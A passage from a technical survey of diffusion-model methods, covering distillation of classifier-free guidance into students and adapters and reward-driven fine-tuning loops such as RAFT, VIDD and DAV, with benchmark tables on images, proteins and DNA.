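| Student, 16 steps | 2.44 (53) | 2.20 (79) | 9.99 (139) | 19.25 (183) | 26.53 (204) |
| Live guidance, 16 DDIM steps | 7.68 (38) | 5.33 (61) | 9.53 (113) | 15.92 (158) | 21.56 (195) |
| Teacher, 1,024 DDIM steps | 2.92 (45) | 2.36 (75) | 9.84 (140) | 17.97 (191) | 23.94 (225) |

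The Inception Score is the better measure of how much of the teacher's guidance the student retains. At $w = 1$, guidance raises the teacher's score from 45 to 140. The one-step student retains 32 percent of that gain, the four-step student 89 percent, and the eight-step student 97 percent. At $w = 4$, students with four to sixteen steps retain 88 to 90 percent, so strong guidance is somewhat harder to copy and steps beyond four don't help. Stochastic sampling takes a double-length step and then goes partway back by adding fresh noise. A student trained for it retains 97 percent of the gain at $w = 4$ with eight steps, though its FID is slightly worse at 27.84.

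FID alone is a misleading measure of how well a student copies its teacher. At $w = 1$, the one-step student has the lowest FID in the table, although it matches the teacher least closely. The teacher's FID is already rising at that guidance scale, so a student that reproduces only part of the guidance effect can have a lower FID than the teacher.

Training the student on a whole range of guidance scales reduced its sample quality only slightly, and only under strong guidance. At $w = 1$ with four steps, this student had an FID of 7.95 and an Inception Score of 129, both better than the 8.23 and 119 of a student trained for that scale only. At $w = 4$ with four steps, the single-scale student had a higher Inception Score, 220 compared with 207, but a slightly worse FID.

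Meng and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 256 times on ImageNet, based on 8 evaluations for the student and 2,048 for the teacher. But hardly anyone would run the teacher for 1,024 steps. At $w = 0.3$, live guidance reached an FID of 2.80 with 64 steps (128 evaluations), while the student reached 2.17 with four steps (four evaluations), so the practical speed-up there is about 32 times. Removing the second evaluation at each step accounts for a factor of two, and taking fewer steps accounts for the rest.

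The method also worked on Stable Diffusion, where the first stage took only 3,000 updates. The table compares it at $w = 8$ with DPM++, a fast sampler that still runs live guidance:

| Steps | Distilled student: FID | Distilled student: CLIPScore | DPM++: FID | DPM++: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.3 | 0.27 | 98.8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 0.30 | 34.1 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 0.30 | 25.6 | 0.32 |

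At eight steps DPM++ is slightly ahead, but it uses 16 evaluations to the student's 8. With 8 evaluations each, the student has the better FID (26.9 against 34.1) and about the same CLIPScore. Paid online raters preferred the two-step student to DPM++ with four guided steps 60 percent of the time, though the student used a quarter of the evaluations. Meng and colleagues describe these ratings as noisy.

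### Leaving the original model frozen

Meng and colleagues retrained every weight in the network. Later experiments got much the same result by freezing the original model and training a small addition to it. (NoiseRefine also freezes the generator, but it replaces guidance by changing the starting noise.)

Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, put small trainable networks, called adapters, beside the frozen model's attention layers. If $f_\theta$ is a frozen layer and $Z$ its input, the layer's new output is

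$$\tilde f(Z, \gamma, t, c) = f_\theta(Z, t, c) + g_\psi(Z, \gamma, t, c)$$

Training updates only the adapter $g_\psi$, which takes the scale $\gamma = 1 + w$, the time, and the prompt as inputs. The loss is again the squared distance to the guided prediction.

Jensen and Sadat also changed the training inputs. Meng and colleagues trained on real images with noise added, but a guided sampler produces different noisy images because guidance changes every step. Jensen and Sadat therefore ran the guided sampler first and saved each intermediate image with its guided prediction. Training on these pairs doesn't require real images or keeping the teacher in memory. For text-to-image models, 500 captions with one sampling run each were enough.

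They tested the method on DiT (a transformer that generates images of ImageNet classes) and on two versions of Stable Diffusion. In the table below, precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region occupied by real ones.

| Model | Method | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | No guidance | 12.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| | Live guidance | 5.30 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| | Full-model distillation | 5.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
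| | Adapters | 5.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | No guidance | 49.94 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| | Live guidance | 20.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| | Adapters | 21.09 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No guidance | 60.30 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| | Live guidance | 22.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| | Adapters | 22.98 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

On both text-to-image models, the adapters retain more than 99 percent of the improvement in FID. They also lose as much variety as live guidance does, with the same recall. On DiT, their FID is better than the teacher's, but their precision is lower and their recall is higher, as would happen with slightly weaker guidance. Jensen and Sadat ran each method at the scale that gave its best FID, so the small differences are weak evidence of which method copies the teacher more closely.

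The savings in training are clearer. On DiT, the adapters have 16 million trainable parameters, compared with 676 million for the full model. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, each update was about 4.5 times as fast, but memory use fell only from 17.7 to 16.8 gigabytes. For both Stable Diffusion models, adapter training fit within the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but full-model distillation did not.

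Much of the adapters' advantage in FID seems to come from their training inputs. Their FID was 5.03, but it rose to 5.54 when they were trained on noisy real images. If the full-model student was also trained on noisy real images, as in the original method, then most of its disadvantage came from those inputs rather than from retraining all the weights.

*Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (Hsiao, Khodadadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a separate guide network that takes the guidance scale, the time and the prompt, and adds its output to the later layers of a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5. The full version also processes the noisy image and has 361 million parameters, 42 percent as many as the base model. It cuts the arithmetic per step by only a third, because the guide network requires a lot of computation. The tiny version, which does not process the noisy image, has 8 million parameters,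 about 1 percent as many as the base model, and cuts the arithmetic almost in half.

They measured FID and CLIPScore but not precision or recall. These are the FIDs with 50 steps:

| Method | $w=2$ | $w=4$ | $w=6$ | $w=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live guidance | 17.5 | 16 | 18.7 | 21 |
| Full guide network | 43.05 | 24.00 | 18.47 | 18.19 |
| Tiny guide network | 52.27 | 32.27 | 28.90 | 19.74 |

At $w = 8$ both guide networks did slightly better than live guidance, but at $w = 2$ they did far worse. Hsiao and colleagues explain that the guide network adds only a weak signal at low scales, which leaves the images close to unguided ones. The user can still choose a scale, but a low setting does not have the same effect as with live guidance.

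The CLIPScores are harder to interpret. At $w = 8$, the full guide network scored 30.1 and live guidance 26.6. At $w = 4$, live guidance with eight DDIM steps also scored higher than the 50-step version, 28.4 to 26.6, despite a very poor FID of 57.6. Either CLIPScore doesn't reflect an obvious loss of quality, or the scores in the two rows aren't comparable. In a user study with 90 participants and about 1,800 votes, live guidance got 56 percent of the votes and the full guide network 44 percent, so people did notice some loss of quality, but not a large one.

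The tiny network performed poorly when Hsiao and colleagues also reduced the number of steps. At $w = 8$ with eight steps, its FID was 36.2, compared with 24.0 for a tiny network trained only for that scale. Training for a range of scales evidently makes a network with 8 million parameters much worse, whereas the full-size students on ImageNet lost only some Inception Score at the strongest setting.

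Freezing the base model also lets people reuse the small network. Hsiao and colleagues attached theirs, without retraining, to versions of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for watercolours, realistic pictures and cartoons, and reported scores comparable to those of live guidance. Jensen and Sadat combined their adapters with ControlNet and IP-Adapter, two add-ons that let users steer a model with images. A developer who distills the full model may have to repeat the work for each fine-tuned version.

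### Scales outside the training range

The guidance formula accepts any scale $\gamma$, but a student is trained only on a limited range. Jensen and Sadat trained two DiT students for $\gamma$ between 1 and 6, one by full-model distillation and one with adapters, then sampled from both outside that range. The full-model student's images broke down completely, while the adapter student still produced recognizable images.

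The only evidence for this is sample images. They show that full-model distillation can fail in this way, but not how often it does or how far outside the range the adapters keep working. Recognizable images also don't prove that the adapters apply the requested amount of guidance. Testing that would require comparing them with live guidance at the same scales.

The test also doesn't isolate the cause, because the students differ in their number of trainable parameters and perhaps in their training inputs, as well as in whether the original weights are frozen. The frozen weights may well be the cause. With adapters, the original model still supplies a sensible prediction, and a faulty adapter only adds an error to it, whereas in a fully retrained network an unfamiliar scale can disturb every layer. A fairer test would train both kinds of student on the same saved guided images and measure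 how far each departs from live guidance as the scale moves out of range.

Developers can avoid the problem by training on a wider range of guidance scales. Meng and colleagues trained their Stable Diffusion student on scales from 2 to 14. They saw no clear use for going beyond that range, since people rarely use the teacher outside the usual scales either.

### Building guidance into the original training

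Distillation needs a finished teacher. Two other methods train a model to give guided predictions from the start.

Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, changed the target of ordinary diffusion training. Instead of predicting the noise $\epsilon$, the network learns to predict

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + m\;\mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

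The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracket as a constant. The two predictions in the bracket come from a copy of the network that uses a running average of its weights. Training also removes the prompt from some examples so that the network keeps learning to predict without one. This method is called model guidance.

The strength $m$ is not the usual guidance scale, because the target moves as the network learns. Write $\epsilon^*$ for the prediction that ordinary conditional training would give. With a perfect network and $m < 1$, training settles where $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) = \epsilon^* + m\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$, which rearranges to

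$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) = \epsilon^* + \frac{m}{1-m}\,\big[\epsilon^* - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

This is classifier-free guidance at scale $w = m/(1-m)$. For example, a strength of $m = 0.5$ gives $w = 1$, and $m = 0.8$ gives $w = 4$.

The second method is guidance-free training, from *Visual Generation Without Guidance* (2025). *SCALE* (2026) summarizes how it works. Set $\beta = 1/(1+w)$ and solve the guidance formula for the ordinary conditional prediction:

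$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) = \beta\,\tilde\epsilon(x_t, c) + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The network outputs the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ directly, and the training program mixes it with the unprompted prediction before comparing the result with the true noise. Because $\beta$ is an input, users can choose the strength of guidance when they sample. With perfect networks, the two methods give the same prediction when $\beta = 1 - m$.

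Unlike distillation, both methods include the true noise added to real images in the loss, so the models keep learning from the data instead of only reproducing a teacher's predictions, including its mistakes. The drawback is that the developer has to decide on guidance before or during the main training run, while distillation can start from a model that someone else has released. The second stage of Meng and colleagues' distillation method also reduces the number of sampling steps.

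The results on 256-pixel ImageNet images are strong. Tang and colleagues report these figures for DiT-XL/2 and for SiT-XL/2, a related flow-based model:

| Model | Method | FID | Precision | Recall | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 9.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| | Live guidance | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
| | Model guidance | 2.03 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
| SiT-XL/2 | No guidance | 8.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
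| | Live guidance | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| | Model guidance | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

(The FIDs for DiT are not comparable with those of Jensen and Sadat, who measured live guidance at 5.30 because they used fewer images and a different reference set.)

Model guidance recovers most of the recall that live guidance loses, with slightly lower precision. The Inception Score of SiT also rose, from 278 to 322. Weaker guidance could also trade precision for recall, but it would normally lower the Inception Score. Perfect networks would end up with the same predictions under both methods, so the improvement probably comes from how real networks learn. Tang and colleagues suspect that learning the unprompted task takes capacity away from the main one. This doesn't fully account for the difference, because their basic version still learns both tasks.

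*Visual Generation Without Guidance* reports that guidance-free training achieves performance comparable to guidance applied during sampling, with half the sampling compute, on several types of image model. In *DualTSR*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend model guidance beyond ordinary image generation, using it in a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs of text.

*SCALE* argues that both guidance distillation and guidance-free training remain tied to the distribution that classifier-free guidance produces. They generate guided images with less compute but keep the faults of guidance itself. This is right for a distilled student, since its loss is lowest when it matches the teacher exactly. The higher recall that Tang and colleagues measured suggests that training on real data leaves a little more room for improvement.

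### Speed, control and negative prompts

Halving the number of evaluations does not always halve the waiting time, because live guidance can process the prompted and unprompted inputs together, as a batch of two. Meng and colleagues point out that on hardware with spare capacity, distillation then mainly saves memory. Hsiao and colleagues add that a separate guide network is hard to run efficiently because it has to work in parallel with the base model. Models with guidance built into their weights avoid this difficulty, and Tang and colleagues measured nearly double the speed.

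A student that takes the guidance scale as an input lets users choose between closer adherence to the prompt and more variety, at least within the range of scales it was trained on. If the student is trained for a single scale, the developer makes that choice for every user. There is little reason to accept this limit for a full-size network, given how well one student covered the whole range on ImageNet.

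A more general loss is the ability to use negative prompts. With live guidance, a user can replace the null token with a description of something unwanted, such as "blurry" or "text". The formula then pushes the image away from that description instead of away from the average unprompted image. A distilled student has the null token's contribution built into its single prediction, so the user can't replace it. The user could run the student again with the negative prompt and extrapolate between the two outputs, but that brings back the second evaluation and applies guidance to outputs that already include it. If the student consists of adapters on a frozen base model, the user can switch them off and use live guidance, with its second evaluation, for the images that need it.

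A student could also learn to handle negative prompts by taking the unwanted description as another input during training. The guidance formula would supply an exact target for every pair of prompts, as it does for every scale. But the student would have to learn from a far larger set of combinations, and none of the students described here was trained this way.

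## Experiments that train on best-of-n and particle-selected samples

Search has no formula that gives the student its target, as classifier-free guidance does, so developers have to run the search, score the results and train the student on the samples it selects. They usually repeat the process, because a better model makes the next search more productive. Researchers call this loop expert iteration. The reward can be any function that returns a number, such as the file size of a compressed image or the output of a chemistry program.

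### The simplest loop

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) dates from 2023 and is the simplest version. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, list it among the main methods that train a model on its own best outputs. For a text-to-image model, the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Generate $n$ images for each prompt with the current model.
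3. Score the images and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on the winners with the ordinary denoising loss.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model.

Steps 2 and 3 are best-of-n, and step 4 is normal training on images. Gradients don't have to pass through the sampler or the reward model, so the loop needs little more memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

Best-of-n works poorly when good images are rare. If one image in 1,000 has the feature the developer wants, best-of-4 finds one for only 0.4 percent of prompts, so nearly all the training images lack it. The ranking also doesn't account for how far the model has moved from the base model, so the drift compounds over $k$ rounds as $F^{n^k}$. VIDD and DAV replace best-of-n with a search that starts before the samples are finished, and importance weighting corrects for the drift.

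### Distilling one denoising step at a time

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, wanted to optimize rewards that come from protein-folding and docking programs. Their method, VIDD (value-guided iterative distillation for diffusion models), judges single denoising steps instead of finished samples. The teacher takes the base model's distribution over next steps and reweights it by how much each step improves the outlook:

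$$p^\star(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{v_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - v_t(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The soft value $v_t(x) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha) \mid x_t = x]$ is an average of the rewards that a noisy sample could still reach, with extra weight on the best outcomes. A teacher that used this value to guide sampling at every step would produce approximately the reward-tilted distribution.

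Training repeats these steps:

1. Roll-in: generate a batch of full trajectories, some with the base model and the rest with a lagged copy of the student. Keep every noisy state along the way.
2. Roll-out: from each noisy state $x_t$, take one denoising step with the lagged copy to reach a new state $\bar{x}_{t-1}$. Estimate the value of both states by giving their predicted clean samples to the reward function.
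3. Distillation: raise the student's log-probability of the step from $x_t$ to $\bar{x}_{t-1}$, with weight $\exp((\hat v_{t-1} - \hat v_t)/\alpha)$.
4. After every $K$ updates, replace the lagged copy with the current student.

At $\alpha = 1$, a step that raises the predicted reward from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a weight of 1.22, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 gets 0.82. These weights favor the better step only mildly, so most of the progress comes from refreshing the lagged copy many times, with each refresh making the improved model the new starting point.

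The reward affects the update only through the weight, which training treats as a constant. The gradient passes only through the student's log-probability, so the reward can be a lookup table or an external program.

VIDD is also off-policy, meaning that the noisy states it trains on need not come from the model being trained. DDPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, maximizes the average reward of the model's own samples, and its gradient formula holds only for samples from the current model. VIDD instead minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ separately at each noisy state, and the best next step from a state does not depend on which model produced that state. Developers can therefore keep training on states from the base model, including ones that the student would rarely reach. The roll-out step is less flexible, because the weights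 are correct only for steps that the lagged copy proposes.

### VIDD on proteins, DNA and small molecules

Su and colleagues ran experiments on proteins, DNA and small molecules, but not images. Their protein tasks start from EvoDiff, a diffusion model for protein sequences. One task rewards the share of a protein that folds into β-sheets, a common structural element. Two others reward predicted binding to a target, PD-L1 or IFNAR2, judged mainly by ipTM, a confidence score from the structure predictor AlphaFold2-Multimer. The DNA task rewards the predicted activity of enhancers, which are sequences that switch genes on. The small-molecule task rewards a docking program's estimate of binding strength.

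Training took 10,000 updates for proteins and 2,000 for DNA, both with batches of 32, and 1,000 updates for molecules with batches of 1,024. The lagged copy was refreshed every 5 to 50 updates, or 50 to 2,000 times in total, depending on the task. The table compares VIDD with DDPO and with a simpler baseline that samples from the base model and weights the ordinary training loss by reward.

| Task | Measure | Base model | Reward-weighted training | DDPO | VIDD |
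|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-sheet protein | β-sheet share (reward) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| | Folding confidence | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| | Diversity | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| PD-L1 binder | ipTM (main reward) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| | Diversity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| IFNAR2 binder | ipTM (main reward) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| | Diversity | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
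| DNA enhancer | Predicted activity | 0.14 | 1.17 | 7.38 | 8.28 |
| | Accessibility (held out) | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Small molecule | Docking score (reward) | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| | Diversity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

VIDD has the highest reward on every task, though its lead over DDPO is small for β-sheets and PD-L1. The DNA evidence is stronger than the rest because the activity scores come from a second predictor, trained on different data from the reward predictor. Accessibility is measured by an independent classifier that predicts whether a cell's machinery could reach the sequence. Most of VIDD's sequences pass this test, while nearly all of DDPO's fail. However, the frequencies of three-letter patterns in VIDD's sequences correlate only weakly with those in real enhancers (0.16, compared with 0.40 for DDPO).

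VIDD also scores higher on pDockQ, a held-out docking measure, in both binder tasks, with 0.42 against 0.24 for PD-L1 and 0.12 against 0.05 for IFNAR2. Folding confidence may not be a held-out measure for the β-sheet task. The listed settings give β-sheet share as the only reward, but Su and colleagues also describe folding confidence as a reward signal.

Although VIDD minimizes the forward KL, diversity fell from about 0.9 to between 0.52 and 0.55 on all three protein tasks. On IFNAR2 it fell further than with DDPO, but DDPO gained only about a third as much ipTM. Su and colleagues point out that none of the other methods reached VIDD's level of reward, so diversity can't be compared at that level.

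DRAKES sends the reward's gradient back through the sampler. With a KL penalty, it reached an activity of 5.61 on DNA, lower than VIDD's, but its accessibility score was 0.93 and its pattern correlation 0.89. VIDD's advantage is in the reward it was trained to raise, so a developer who cares more about natural-looking sequences might prefer DRAKES when the reward has a gradient.

### Search as the E-step

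Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tested a similar loop on both images and DNA. Their method, DAV, treats search and distillation as the two halves of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way of fitting models that have hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the denoising trajectory. Leaving out a discount factor, the loop raises a lower bound:

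$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\big[e^{r/\alpha}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[r]}{\alpha} - \mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the current model's distribution over trajectories, and $\eta$ is the distribution of the trajectories that the search returns. The E-step fixes the model and looks for the best $\eta$, which is $p_\theta$ tilted by the exponentiated reward. The M-step fixes $\eta$ and trains the model to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\eta \,\|\, p_\theta)$. If both steps are exact, they can never lower the bound. The search is approximate, so this guarantee does not hold in practice, but Lee and colleagues found that the bound rose consistently during training.

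The KL term compares the search with the current model, so after the first round the bound no longer includes the base model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the base model's denoising steps.

The E-step builds each trajectory as follows:

1. At noisy state $x_t$, compute the gradient of the reward on the predicted clean image and shift the mean of the next denoising step in that direction.
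2. Draw $M$ candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from the shifted distribution.
3. Weight each candidate by $\exp(\gamma^{t-1} r(\hat x_0)/\alpha)$, and multiply by a factor that corrects for the shift.
4. Pick one candidate at random in proportion to its weight, and continue from there.

If the reward has no gradient, the search skips the shift. The search selects only among candidates for the same trajectory, so copies of one high-scoring trajectory cannot fill the batch, as they can in SMC steering. The M-step then raises the model's log-probability of every step in the selected trajectories, with equal weight.

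The discount $\gamma$ reduces the influence of the reward early on, when the predicted image is blurry. For images, Lee and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.005$, 50 denoising steps and four candidates. If two candidates differ by 0.1 in predicted aesthetic score, then before the correction for the shift, the better one is 12 percent more likely to be selected at the first step and almost 500 million times as likely at the last. The search therefore starts close to ordinary sampling and ends up picking the best of the four candidates at each step.

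### DAV on images and DNA

The image experiment fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. Training ran for 100 rounds, with one update per round on a batch of 64. ImageReward was a held-out metric, and diversity was the average LPIPS distance between images, where higher means more varied. The baselines were DDPO and DRaFT, each with and without a KL penalty. DRaFT sends the reward's gradient back through the sampler. Scores for the baselines without the penalty come from the last checkpoint before the model collapsed.

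| Method | Aesthetic score (reward) | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| DDPO | 6.84 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 72 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 83 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty | 6.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 220 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 82 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 99 |

The fairest comparison is between DAV-KL and DDPO with a KL penalty, because their aesthetic scores are almost equal. DAV-KL had a much higher ImageReward (1.13 against 0.47) and more variety (0.58 against 0.47). Plain DAV reached the highest aesthetic score without lowering ImageReward, but its images were less varied than the base model's. DAV also used far more computation than DRaFT, taking 82 GPU hours to reach an aesthetic score of 8.04, while DRaFT reached 7.22 in under two.

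Forty animal prompts are a narrow test. A model could score well by learning one attractive style for animals, and the scores wouldn't measure whether it also improved on street scenes or lettering.

Lee and colleagues also rewarded images for being easy or hard to compress. These rewards are not differentiable, so the search had no gradient to use. They raised the number of candidates to 16 and trained DAV-KL for six rounds. It beat DDPO trained for 100 epochs with about half the computation (14 GPU hours versus 29). Under the reward for easy compression, the images kept each animal's main features but lost the background.

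For DNA, DAV used the same kind of base model and the same two-predictor evaluation as VIDD. It trained for 200 rounds with ten candidates per step. Predicted clean sequences are unreliable early in sampling, so the M-step ignored the first 80 of the 128 denoising steps. The means over six training runs were:

| Method | Predicted activity | Accessibility (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
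| Base model | 0.13 | 0.02 | 111.6 |
| DDPO | 7.51 | 0.13 | 49.1 |
| VIDD | 7.31 | 0.55 | 64.3 |
| DAV | 7.71 | 0.55 | 87.9 |

Diversity here is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one sequence into another. At similar activity, DAV kept 79 percent of the base model's diversity and VIDD kept 58 percent. Both methods train with a forward KL, so the choice of loss cannot explain the difference.

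VIDD also did worse in these runs than in its original evaluation, where its activity was 8.28 and its accessibility 0.82, even though Lee and colleagues used the official code and settings. They report means over six runs, while Su and colleagues report medians over generated samples, which may explain part of the gap. But the standard deviation of VIDD's accessibility across runs was 0.43, compared with 0.11 for DAV, so some VIDD runs evidently succeeded and others failed almost completely.

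### Collapse and the Wasserstein penalty

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, kept every sample and weighted it by its reward. If $v_\theta$ is the velocity that the flow-matching model predicts and $u$ is the correct velocity for a given pair of noise and image, the weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t) - u\rVert^2\big]$$

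where $x$ is the finished image and $w(x) \ge 0$ increases with its reward. If the dataset stays fixed, the reweighting happens once. If the current model supplies each new dataset, the weights compound, as they do in repeated exponential weighting. Starting from a distribution $q$, a perfect student has after $N$ rounds learned

$$q_N(x) = \frac{w(x)^N q(x)}{Z_N}$$

Suppose the best image has weight 1 and another has weight 0.9. After 50 rounds, the second image's probability relative to the first falls to 0.5 percent of its original value, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. If a single image has the highest weight, the model converges to producing only that image. Ferbach and colleagues proved the same kind of collapse for curated data.

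A KL penalty would prevent the collapse, but it is expensive for flow models. Their samplers are usually deterministic, so the steps have no probabilities to compare, and finding the probability of a finished image requires an integral along its entire path. Fan and colleagues penalize the Wasserstein-2 distance instead:

$$W_2^2(p, q) = \min \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y\rVert^2$$

The minimum is over all ways of pairing samples $x$ from $p$ with samples $y$ from $q$. Finding the best pairing is hard too, but any particular pairing gives an upper bound. One can pair the two models' images by starting both from the same noise. If $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's velocity and $L$ limits how quickly it changes from one image to a nearby one, the images can differ by only so much:

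$$W_2^2(p_\theta, p_{\text{ref}}) \le e^{2L} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

The right-hand side is easy to penalize during training because it only compares the outputs of two networks on the same noisy images. Fan and colleagues report that the penalty let them trade reward against diversity in image compression and text-image alignment, and that training without it could collapse.

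The Wasserstein distance and the KL divergence penalise different changes. Images that differ only slightly from the base model's add little to the Wasserstein distance, even if the base model would never produce them, whereas they would make the KL divergence infinite. In principle, the Wasserstein penalty should therefore be better at preserving variety than at preventing small artefacts that raise the reward.

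### Correcting the weights for drift

Denker and colleagues changed the selection itself so that every round aims at the same target. They want the base model tilted once by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\alpha$. A sample from the current model should then get the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\lambda}\right)\prod_t \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{current}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

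The product compares how likely the two models were to take the same denoising steps, and the program can compute it during sampling. A sample that the current model produces too often gets a lower weight.

In the earlier example with three types of image, repeating the exponential weighting without correction raised the share of the highest-reward type from 21 percent after one round to 78 percent after three. With the correction, all three types have the same weight, 1.75, once the first round has reached its target, so a further round leaves their shares unchanged.

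These weights are often extremely uneven for large samples such as images, and a few samples would dominate the training set. Denker and colleagues therefore accept each sample with probability $\min(1, w/c)$. They adjust $c$ until a chosen share of samples passes, usually between 10 and 60 percent. Capping the probability at 1 means that one round may get only part of the way to the target. They prove that the quantity

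$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{current}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[r]}{\lambda}$$

never rises from one round to the next, where the distributions are over whole trajectories. The tilted distribution is its minimum. The proof assumes perfect training in each round, but on a task of sharpening low-resolution photographs of flowers, the measured value also fell steadily.

Their most detailed experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The base model had 1.1 million parameters, and training ran for 50 rounds of 50 updates, with a batch size of 256 and a buffer of 2,048 accepted samples. With a reward of 1 for the requested digit and 0 for anything else, 89 to 96 percent of samples showed the right digit, depending on which one was requested. A smooth reward, the classifier's log-probability, gave 91 to 98 percent.

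With the smooth reward, Denker and colleagues' method had higher accuracy than a reinforcement-learning-style baseline for three of the five digits and a better FID for two. They nevertheless say that it consistently beats the baseline on accuracy and FID. Both measures depend on the classifier that supplied the reward, so neither is fully held out.

The temperature experiment is more informative about diversity. For the digit 2, $\lambda = 0.5$ already gave almost all of the accuracy gain. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 raised accuracy only from 98.3 to 99.0 percent, while FID worsened from 85 to 150 and the samples became less varied.

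The paper also reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward on three prompts, including one for a green rabbit. All the fine-tuning methods improved the reward. Adjoint Matching, which uses the reward's gradient, reached the highest score but lost more diversity and needed much more memory. Three prompts are too few to show how well the paper's method would work for general fine-tuning, and ImageReward was both the training reward and the reported score.

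### How the loops differ

| Method | What it selects | Which model searches | What ties the student to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | The best of $n$ finished samples | The current model | Nothing in the basic loop |
| VIDD | Every proposed step, weighted | A lagged copy of the student | Some training states come from the base model |
| DAV | One of $M$ candidates at each step | The current model | Nothing; DAV-KL adds a KL penalty |
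| Iterative importance fine-tuning | Finished samples, accepted at random by weight | The current model | The base model's probabilities in the weight, and a KL penalty |
| Online reward-weighted flow matching | Every finished sample, weighted | The current model | A Wasserstein penalty |

At a low temperature $\alpha$, weighting all samples by reward is effectively the same as keeping only the best. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, exponential weights multiply the effective number of samples by $\exp(-s^2/\alpha^2)$. At $s/\alpha = 2$, a batch of 64 has an effective size of about one. This helps explain why reward-weighted training on finished samples barely improved the binder proteins, for which good samples are rare. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem with images. The aesthetic score did not rise when they replaced DAV's search with reward weighting of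 ordinary samples.

Finding better samples therefore seems to matter more than how the loss weights them. But more candidates do not necessarily make the search stronger. In DAV, changing the number of candidates per step had little effect on the reward, and using many candidates sometimes lowered ImageReward and CLIPScore.

The evidence on how often to refresh the searcher points to a middle course. Lee and colleagues tried keeping the original model as the searcher throughout, and the aesthetic score again failed to rise. At the other extreme, Su and colleagues refreshed the searcher after every update, and this never gave the highest reward:

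| Updates between refreshes | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, predicted activity | 7.06 | 8.28 | 7.76 | 7.71 | 7.23 |
| PD-L1 binder, total reward | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| IFNAR2 binder, total reward | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

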